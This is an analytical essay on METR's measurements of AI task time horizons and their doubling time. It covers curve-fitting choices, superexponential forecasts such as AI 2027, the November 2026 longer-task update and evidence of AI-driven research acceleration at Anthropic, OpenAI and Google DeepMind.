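Suppose the doubling time shrank smoothly from 175 days at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 105 days at Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models would give a doubling time of 131 days, the same as METR's January estimate. Time horizons would be about a quarter above that line for models at both ends and about a tenth below it for those in the middle.

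METR's uncertainty interval for a single model's horizon often extends a factor of two in each direction. Much of that error is common to the models, but the rest can easily hide a bend this small. If the curve continued, though, the horizon would be 2.4 times the straight-line forecast after one more year and nearly seven times the forecast after two.

A curve with more parameters always fits at least as well as the straight line it includes, so a fair comparison has to penalize them. To choose between one line and a line with a bend, Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion:

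n × ln(RSS) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the fitted line or curve. A lower score is better. With twelve models, a line with a bend has two more parameters than a straight line, so it must cut RSS by about a third to score better. A quadratic has one more parameter and must cut RSS by about a fifth.

Epoch AI also tested how well each shape predicted later models, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. But the earliest of these forecasts used only four or five models. The analysts then dropped one model at a time and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of cases. With a dozen models, each deletion is 8% of cases, so a curve can qualify by winning only when one influential model is removed.

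*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared possible shapes for the trend by how well each predicted left-out results, and found hardly any difference. This test is probably a poor way to identify the trend's shape, because thousands of runs determine each model's ability whatever shape the trend has. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from its starting assumption. A power law, which could bend either way, bent upward when fitted, which is some evidence against a slowdown.

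A METR employee replied that most of these curves would fit badly if extended back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly steepening power law would fit best. When the author added the older models, the scores became even closer. The comparison didn't include two joined lines, although the author thought they looked better than a single line on METR's original graph.

### Arguments for a steepening curve

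Because the data is inconclusive, people's expectations depend heavily on theory. The AI Futures Project argues that if an AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen under steady exponential growth. A physicist commenting on the group's blog called superexponential trends "unphysical" and considered exponential growth the natural default.

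Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected the curve to steepen eventually, but probably not much before AI reached an 80% horizon of one month. He thought that projects of a few months and a few years take much the same skills, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work aren't enough for either. In August 2025 he gave a 10 to 15% chance that this effect would halve the average doubling time before the one-month mark. He said Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%.

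One reader pointed out that training gets harder as tasks get longer, which could slow growth. A model learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months for a single attempt, which would make a two-month doubling time hard to sustain.

By 2026, Redwood Research thought growth was already well into the superexponential range for large software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can work on such a task indefinitely. Redwood's judgment covers only this kind of work, and METR's suite has no tasks long enough to test it.

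### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known superexponential forecast is the one behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, as a compromise between METR's long-run estimate and the faster recent ones. In their superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

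4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, the total stays below 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon would become infinite around December 2028.

Lifland gave this case a 45% chance, the same as steady exponential growth, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave slowing growth a 10% chance. These probabilities exclude any speed-up from AI doing AI research, which their model adds separately.

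The table applies their central numbers to later release dates, with and without the 10% shrinkage, and shows the results next to METR's measurements. GPT-5's horizon comes from the old task suite and the others from the new one.

| Model | Released | Steady 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 34 minutes | 34 minutes | 25 minutes |
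| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 58 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 hour 24 minutes | 1 hour 39 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 1 hour 55 minutes | 2 hours 28 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| – | End of 2026 | 7 hours | 21 hours | – |

The first three models fell short of both curves, and Mythos Preview exceeded both. Through April 2026 the two curves never differ by more than 30%, while the interval for GPT-5 alone runs from 8 to 65 minutes. So the measurements can't show whether the doublings were getting shorter in the way Lifland and Jurkovic described.

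The line on the published *AI 2027* graph, which participants in tdko's thread had compared with GPT-5's result, was much steeper than this. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges an error in the graph. It compares the measurements with a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, one of those in which AI overtakes the best human coders in March 2027. The group calculated that 80% horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of that trajectory and 0.66 times the pace of the published line.

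Being on schedule in 2025 therefore supports the forecast's speed but is weak evidence for its shape. The forecast is harder to meet in 2026, because its central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. From Mythos Preview's three hours in April, that would take more than five doublings in under nine months, or one about every seven weeks. A newer version of the group's model, adjusted to match the scenario's speed, reaches about a year of work by the same date, which would take a doubling every month. METR's 228-task suite could not have confirmed either horizon, since its longest task takes 30 hours.

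### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All these comparisons treat each doubling of the horizon as an equal step, which Nguyen and Fithian questioned in October 2026. They refitted METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly. The only shape they imposed was that longer tasks could not become easier on average. The simpler of their two versions is

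log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that a model completes a task that takes a human time t, α is the model's ability, and β is the same for all models. The spline f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes METR's curve with the same slope for every model, which Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline.

In its January note, METR wrote that some kind of spline would be better than its two-parameter curve, but that it had wanted a method people could easily understand. In March, it tried a separate spline for each model and got no better predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think the problem was using separate splines, since a shared spline can draw on the results of all 26 models.

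Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what its length and family would suggest. It allows for repeated runs on the same task tending to agree. If runs were independent, the baseline would predict that a model passes every run or fails every run on about 60% of tasks. The actual share is 83%, so eight runs on one task provide much less information than eight independent trials.

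Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both spline versions scored better than the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from the six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fitted spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

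### Does the flat stretch explain the speed-up?

Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they are not challenging the exponential growth in horizons, and they don't discuss whether it sped up. But the leading models crossed the flat stretch mostly in 2024, so some of the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 plausibly came from easy doublings.

A crude check is to leave out every doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. The table does this with METR's January horizons, using the old-suite figure for GPT-2.

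| Period | Days | Doublings | Doublings between 2 and 30 minutes | Doubling time | Doubling time without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 1,489 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 231 days | 264 days |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 632 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 184 days | about 1,850 days |
| o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 354 | 3.1 | 0 | 115 days | 115 days |

Growth after o1 was entirely above the flat stretch, and it was twice as fast as growth before GPT-4. Discounting the easy doublings therefore makes the speed-up later and sharper but doesn't remove it. The discount is clearly too harsh, because it implies almost no progress between GPT-4 and o1, when the success rate on METR's HCAST tasks rose from 23% to 54%.

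A better reason not to discount METR's published horizons is that METR fits each model's curve to tasks of every length. Results on tasks of a few seconds or several hours therefore also influence where the 50% point falls, which keeps a horizon from jumping across the flat stretch after a small gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability scores, α, match METR's horizons closely when put on the same scale (R² = 0.996), with a typical difference of about an eighth of the horizon. Their own improved horizons differ more from METR's than the ability scores do.

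METR's graph is therefore close to a graph of ability, even if some of its points are poor estimates of a time. The acceleration it shows is also an acceleration in ability, on a scale where each step multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. The flat stretch would mainly distort a graph of the improved horizons, where steady progress through 2024 could look like a sudden jump. The flat stretch is also a reason not to rely heavily on the exact date or size of a breakpoint in that year.

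Nguyen and Fithian warn that the match with ability is partly luck. The match depends on the spline being nearly straight over most of its length, and they see no reason why the pattern should continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, where difficulty might level off again or rise more steeply. The same uncertainty applies to the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used a month later.

### How far errors in human times could move the trend

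In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for failed attempts never changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

The horizons were less secure:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking account of failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.
- With a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, a factor of 2.3, a five-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about two hours to nearly twelve.

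METR's March note gives a similar figure for the spread, a factor of about 2.2.

The doubling time changes little because most of these errors affect early and late models alike. Even if failed attempts raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, that would add only 0.2 doublings, or 3%, to the 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

Random errors in the human times are more of a problem for deciding whether the curve is steepening. METR's correction for these errors, which is very uncertain, barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but cut Opus 4.6's by 36%. An error confined to the newest models hardly changes the slope of a line fitted to a dozen points, but it can create an upward bend at the end.

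ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, it would be 10% shorter if this bias made tasks of several hours look 1.65 times too short relative to tasks of a few minutes. People's times commonly differ by more than that, so the possibility is worth taking seriously.

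ErnestScribbler's result is compatible with the flat stretch because the two analyses test different assumptions. ErnestScribbler asked whether errors in the human times change the estimated number of days per doubling. Nguyen and Fithian took those times as accurate and asked how much harder tasks become when their length doubles. Even if the estimated doubling time were correct to the day, some doublings would still be much easier for AI than others.

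The two problems may overlap, though. If many recorded times between 2 and 30 minutes are wrong, tasks in that range will be partly out of order, and difficulty will seem to depend less on length than it does. These errors could explain why the spline flattens only in that range only if they are worse there than elsewhere. Checking this would require fitting the spline and the uncertain human times together.

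## November 2026: the estimate of 3.6 months from longer tasks

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first estimate of the doubling time to include tasks that take people several weeks. The estimate is 3.6 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. METR built TH2, a set of much longer tasks, because its older suite of 228 tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

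### Tasks of up to five working weeks

The longest TH2 tasks would take a person about 200 hours, compared with 30 hours for the longest task in the older suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added these tasks and some more open-ended work to the original tasks.

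METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Few projects stay that tightly connected for 200 hours, which is why Ajeya Cotra doubted in March that time horizons would remain meaningful for such long tasks.

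METR ran few formal human attempts at the new tasks. It paid experts $200 to $350 an hour, so one attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $70,000. Only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the March 2025 paper succeeded, and at that rate each usable completion time would cost about twice as much. The 2,529 hours of human work behind that paper would cover fewer than 13 attempts at a 200-hour task.

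Most of the human times in the new suite are therefore estimates. METR acknowledges this limitation, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The human times for the longest tasks in the January suite were also mostly estimates, but by late 2026 the leading models' horizons depended mainly on tasks of that length.

METR had earlier found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If errors that large are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average across 25 tasks would typically be wrong by about a quarter.

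Differences in pay may have introduced errors that all go in the same direction and so don't cancel out. METR paid programmers at least $50 an hour for its ordinary timing work, and the TH2 experts earned four to seven times that minimum. If the higher pay attracted faster people, the TH2 tasks look too short relative to the older ones, and so do the horizons of the newest models. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias in METR's earlier data.

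Noise in the estimates has the opposite effect, making the newest horizons look too long, as it did in the older suites. ErnestScribbler's reassuring result for the doubling time may not apply to TH2, because the analysis behind it relies on people's recorded attempts.

Either bias would distort the recent trend most. The older tasks became too easy for the leading models during 2026, so a mismatch between the two sets of human times would look like a change in the growth rate that year.

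### A working week for GPT-6 Astra

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (around 40 hours), according to Faisal, who cites The Information. The highest figure METR had published before was "at least 16 hours", for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The table shows the doubling time between each of five earlier models and GPT-6 Astra. The calculations use a 40-hour working week and an end date of mid-September 2026, the month Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra on its capability index. The doubling times are approximate because the earlier models' horizons come from the 228-task suite.

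| First model | Released | Horizon | Doublings to GPT-6 Astra | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 8.9 | 3.2 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 4.3 | 3.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 3.0 | 3.2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1.7 | 4.2 months |

The doubling times in the table vary between 3.2 and 4.5 months in no clear order, whereas steadily accelerating growth would make them shorter toward the bottom. The two shortest start from GPT-4o, released just after the flat year that followed GPT-4, and from Opus 4.5, released shortly before the large jump to Opus 4.6. From Opus 4.6 onward, the horizon grew at almost exactly the rate METR had fitted in April, one doubling every 129 days.

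The bottom rows are also the least certain. If the TH2 tasks were half or twice as long as METR estimated, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be 20 or 80 hours. The doubling time since Opus 4.6 would then be about ten months or under three, while the doubling time since GPT-4 would only change to 5.0 or 4.0 months.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours was still well ahead of some forecasters' expectations. It reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 more than three months early. Her revised guess was over 100 hours, and reaching 100 would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the new rate.

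### Growth of between five and fifty times a year

The new interval is much wider than METR's earlier ones, especially when converted to yearly growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year | Range for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7.0 months (212 days) | 5.6 to 8.2 months | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.4 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months (131 days) | 3.5 to 5.3 months | 6.9 times | 4.8 to 11 times |
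| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months (89 days) | – | 17 times | – |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 2.1 to 4.9 months | 10 times | 5.5 to 52 times |

In a year, a horizon of one 40-hour working week would grow to five and a half working weeks at the slow end of the November interval and to 52 at the fast end.

The original estimate of seven months is far outside the interval, as is the 196 days (6.4 months) that METR calculated in January for the whole period since 2019. Even the 165 days that the old task suite gave for models since 2023 is above its upper end. The longer tasks therefore support the view that horizons have recently grown faster than their long-run average.

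The results from longer tasks don't show that growth has sped up again. The new estimate of 3.6 months is halfway between the two January figures of 131 and 89 days. Growth would be about a fifth faster than under the 131-day estimate and about a fifth slower than under the 89-day one. Kinniment and colleagues say the result resembles the earlier recent trend.

A rough calculation suggests that the 21-day difference between the November estimate and the 131-day estimate could be due to chance. Their intervals correspond to standard errors of about 22 days for the November estimate and 14 days for the 131-day estimate. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 26 days. The two estimates probably share some errors, because the update kept older tasks, but they would have to share most of them for a 21-day difference to be convincing.

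The interval is also wide enough to include a large speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025. If the 131-day doubling time had halved, it would now be about 66 days. That is just under 2.2 months, barely inside the November interval.

METR's other measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI), combines results into a single score and is similar in purpose to Epoch AI's ECI. In a research note of 5 December, METR wrote that neither index shows a change of trend around the start of 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its main reports.

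In covering the update, Newsroom America and Faisal both give the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months instead of seven, which makes the change of pace harder to follow. A reader who starts from four months will see a slight speed-up in November. One who starts from seven will think the pace has nearly doubled since METR's last estimate, though most of that change was already in the January figures.

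Kinniment and colleagues' naive extrapolation of the trend gives a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. METR would probably need new tasks before then, because the older suite became unreliable at about half the length of its longest task. If the same happens with TH2, measurements will become unreliable at around 100 hours. At the new rate, the horizon would grow from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours to 100 hours in less than five months.

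### Lower success on costlier tasks

Kinniment and colleagues also split the tasks into a cheaper group and a costlier one. Agents succeeded less often on the costlier tasks, but their time horizons doubled at a similar rate in both groups.

This matches METR's earlier result for messier tasks, on which agents succeeded less often but improved at a similar pace. If horizons on the costlier tasks are half as long, for example, agents reach any given horizon on them 3.6 months later.

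The check makes it less likely that the fast trend comes only from cheap tasks, but it can't detect moderate differences because splitting the suite leaves fewer tasks for each estimate. If the whole suite gives an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, the doubling times of two equal halves would have to differ by nearly three months before chance became an unlikely explanation. The check might therefore miss a difference between doubling times of 2.5 and 5 months, even though the first means growth of about 28 times a year and the second about five times.

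### Work that a program cannot score

A program can score most of METR's tasks, and reinforcement learning helps most with such tasks. METR also gave the models work that needs human judgment, because research depends on decisions, such as which direction to pursue, whose success may take months to confirm.

In September, METR (2026) had used a similar mix of tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and assess whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR had access for ten working days and used five tasks. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and it had an objective result. Another tested the model's reasoning where there is no simple answer to check, using conceptual arguments that people had rated.

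For the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the proposals. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models improved somewhat on the evaluation-design task. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar", but it rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A proposal can apparently meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use.

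These ratings show that models improved, but they can't be turned into a doubling time because a change from one verbal rating to another doesn't show how much longer a task the model can now do. METR also has only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

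Even on ordinary software tasks, METR found in earlier work that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. A time horizon based on automatic scoring is therefore likely to be longer than one based on whether a person would accept the result.

A constant gap between the two kinds of scoring would not affect the doubling time. But if models improve mainly at passing tests, the gap will widen and the 3.6-month figure will overstate growth in useful work. There are too few judgment tasks to tell which is happening. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data on internal work to argue that the gap is large and growing.

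Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. He thought fully understanding the models' abilities would take much more work.

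## Signs of a further speed-up since late 2025

METR's estimate of 3.6 months is too uncertain to show whether progress sped up again after October 2025. The main evidence that it did comes from a different measure and a single company. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as before.

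### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team did not try the unreleased models itself.

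The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The series includes unreleased models, which METR dated by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. The table shows how much faster progress has been since October 2025 than from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
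| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The new speed-up would come on top of the one that began in 2024, because the earlier period already includes that faster growth. In a LessWrong comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. Epoch AI had found nearly the same rate, 15.5 points a year, for the leading models of all companies after April 2024.

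METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so including them would hide part of a real speed-up. It isn't possible to tell from the published data which explanation is right.

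METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, or roughly 80% of a 90% increase. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Hiring is one candidate, and by dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it.

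Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers for the pace to double. Capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied researchers' work by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra puts this multiplier at four to nine, and nearer ten by now, because the easiest improvements come first.

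Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12, which is close to her result. But Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too high. Her calculation also assumes both the equal weights and the size of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the reason was that this information could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

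The redacted material seems to have pointed in the same direction as the AECI. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. It called it plausible that the speed-up had passed a factor of two, but said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in that version. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

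### A jump with Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic moved from Opus to Mythos as its largest family of models. One big jump from Mythos would make a line fitted through the whole year steeper, even if models improved at the old rate before and after it. If models are spaced evenly over a year, a jump of J points in the middle raises the fitted slope by 1.5 × J points a year, so a jump of about nine points would be enough to raise the slope from 15 points a year to 29.

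This reading is reasonable if only public models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered it valid until METR added the unreleased models, whose time horizons kept rising faster than the old trend. He says the estimated speed-up was about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to 1.9 times when the newest internal models were added.

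dprkay redrew METR's graph with several different trend lines and concluded that a jump and a steeper slope probably both occurred. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. Researchers need time to turn a better model into further progress, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper line ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. The slope was then 1.69 times the earlier one. Both results are inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for a jump makes the lasting speed-up smaller, but doesn't remove it.

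dprkay's case for a jump is that Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. If better algorithms alone explained that, Anthropic would have had to use unusually little compute for Opus 4.7. METR's statement about training compute doesn't clearly rule out a jump, since it might refer only to the slope.

On dprkay's graph, the Opus models have recently gained about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Opus would soon overtake Mythos if both rates continued, so some of its progress may be catching up, perhaps by learning from Mythos's outputs. Some of the data points may also not be independent. Two internal models have the same dates as public ones and scores within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model.

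The question should become easier to answer once enough models have been released after Mythos Preview. METR can then fit a line to those models alone, and the size of the jump will no longer affect the slope.

### Did Anthropic speed up later than OpenAI?

Another rival explanation is that Anthropic went through the same change as OpenAI, about a year later. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist splits the ECI by company and finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the leading models are not improving at four times the original rate, as they would be if they had sped up twofold both times.

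nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. People attribute the second change to coding agents, but nobody proposed that explanation for the first, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

OpenAI's scores on the ECI fit this account. They rose by about 13 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly less than the trend for reasoning models since 2024. If AI were speeding up research everywhere, OpenAI's scores should have risen faster. The account would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes all developers, since part of Anthropic's progress would then consist of overtaking OpenAI.

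A late start on reinforcement learning explains less about the current pace. METR believes that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025, and a late start would not lead us to expect that. But METR's reasons are redacted.

### Google DeepMind reports a steady pace

Google DeepMind looked for a similar effect and found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on Google's newest model. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. According to Decrypt, the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the new model scored above that trend. The company credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

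In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, nevertheless said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements can both be true if each improvement takes more work than the last, because AI might then do a large share of the work and only keep progress from slowing. The October finding is still the better evidence on Google's pace, because the interview isn't a measurement.

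### OpenAI's agents succeed twice as often

OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents on 18 November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It sorted research tasks by how long a person would need and estimated how often agents finished them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups:

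| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unlike METR's tasks, these are real jobs inside a company. But OpenAI's agents were given different jobs in March and October, whereas METR uses a fixed task suite. Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change with experience. Success varied from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. If a group of tasks consisted only of writing that code, its success rate would be 25%. If monitoring then grew to 39% of the group, the rate would rise to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

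But researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate and hides progress. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), says agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and researchers often ran several sessions at once. Researchers supervising several agents may intervene less in each session, which would raise the measured rate of unaided success. The report cautions that overall progress will probably not keep up with such figures.

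With those reservations, the two groups give a rough estimate of a time horizon. The table below shows the result of fitting METR's logistic curve through them, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
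| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At success rates near those OpenAI observed, horizons grew about as fast as on METR's tasks. The curve became flatter between March and October, so the 80% horizon seems to have grown much more slowly. The estimate in that last row is very sensitive to small changes in the data, because both groups had success rates far below 80%. If the March rate for the longer group had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have doubled every four and a half months.

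### Naam's comparison with benchmark extrapolations

Naam uses the same OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate both what agents can do in real work and how fast they improve. He estimates models' 80% horizons on METR's tasks from their ECI scores, then divides these estimates by the horizons implied by the companies' internal data.

For the models that the companies used, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimates a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is reasonably close to the 16 minutes calculated above for October, so his figures for the companies' internal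 horizons look sound.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is more doubtful, because METR never measured an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Its estimate for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was 3 hours 6 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double every 47 days. Doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about eight hours, which is roughly 40 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 50 times Google's. Naam's larger ratios therefore come mostly from the conversion between the ECI and time horizons, and these smaller ratios are a better guide to the gap.

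Even a 40-fold gap doesn't necessarily mean that agents do that much worse on real work. METR times people who are new to a project. On METR's own software, these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff. If OpenAI's and Google's times are how long their own researchers would need, this alone could explain much of the gap. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and people don't judge it by automatic tests alone, which is Naam's main explanation for the gap.

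Naam replies to three objections in an addendum. One is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, and the calculation above supports this objection. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. Such a lead could explain why the gap is larger for the best model of any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

The remaining objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible. An agent can't finish a job that requires access it doesn't have, however short the job is. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a β of 1, that would make its 80% horizon look a quarter of its true length. But this would affect the growth rate only if the share of impossible tasks changed over time.

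Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than either the METR-based extrapolation or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. This part of his argument matters more for the doubling time, because different ways of timing people can't easily explain it. But it covers four months at one company, during which researchers were changing what they delegated, and it uses the success rate at which the calculation from OpenAI's figures was least stable. Those figures don't show unusually slow growth at success rates of 35% and 50%.

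### Why twice the index growth need not halve the doubling time

If the AECI is right, one might expect Anthropic's time horizons to double in half the time. That depends on how many index points correspond to one doubling:

doublings per year = (index points per year) / (index points per doubling)

dprkay points out that steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a series of ever steeper lines to superexponential growth. This holds exactly only if the number of points per doubling stays the same. The table combines Epoch AI's scores with METR's horizons to show how much it has varied, using 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

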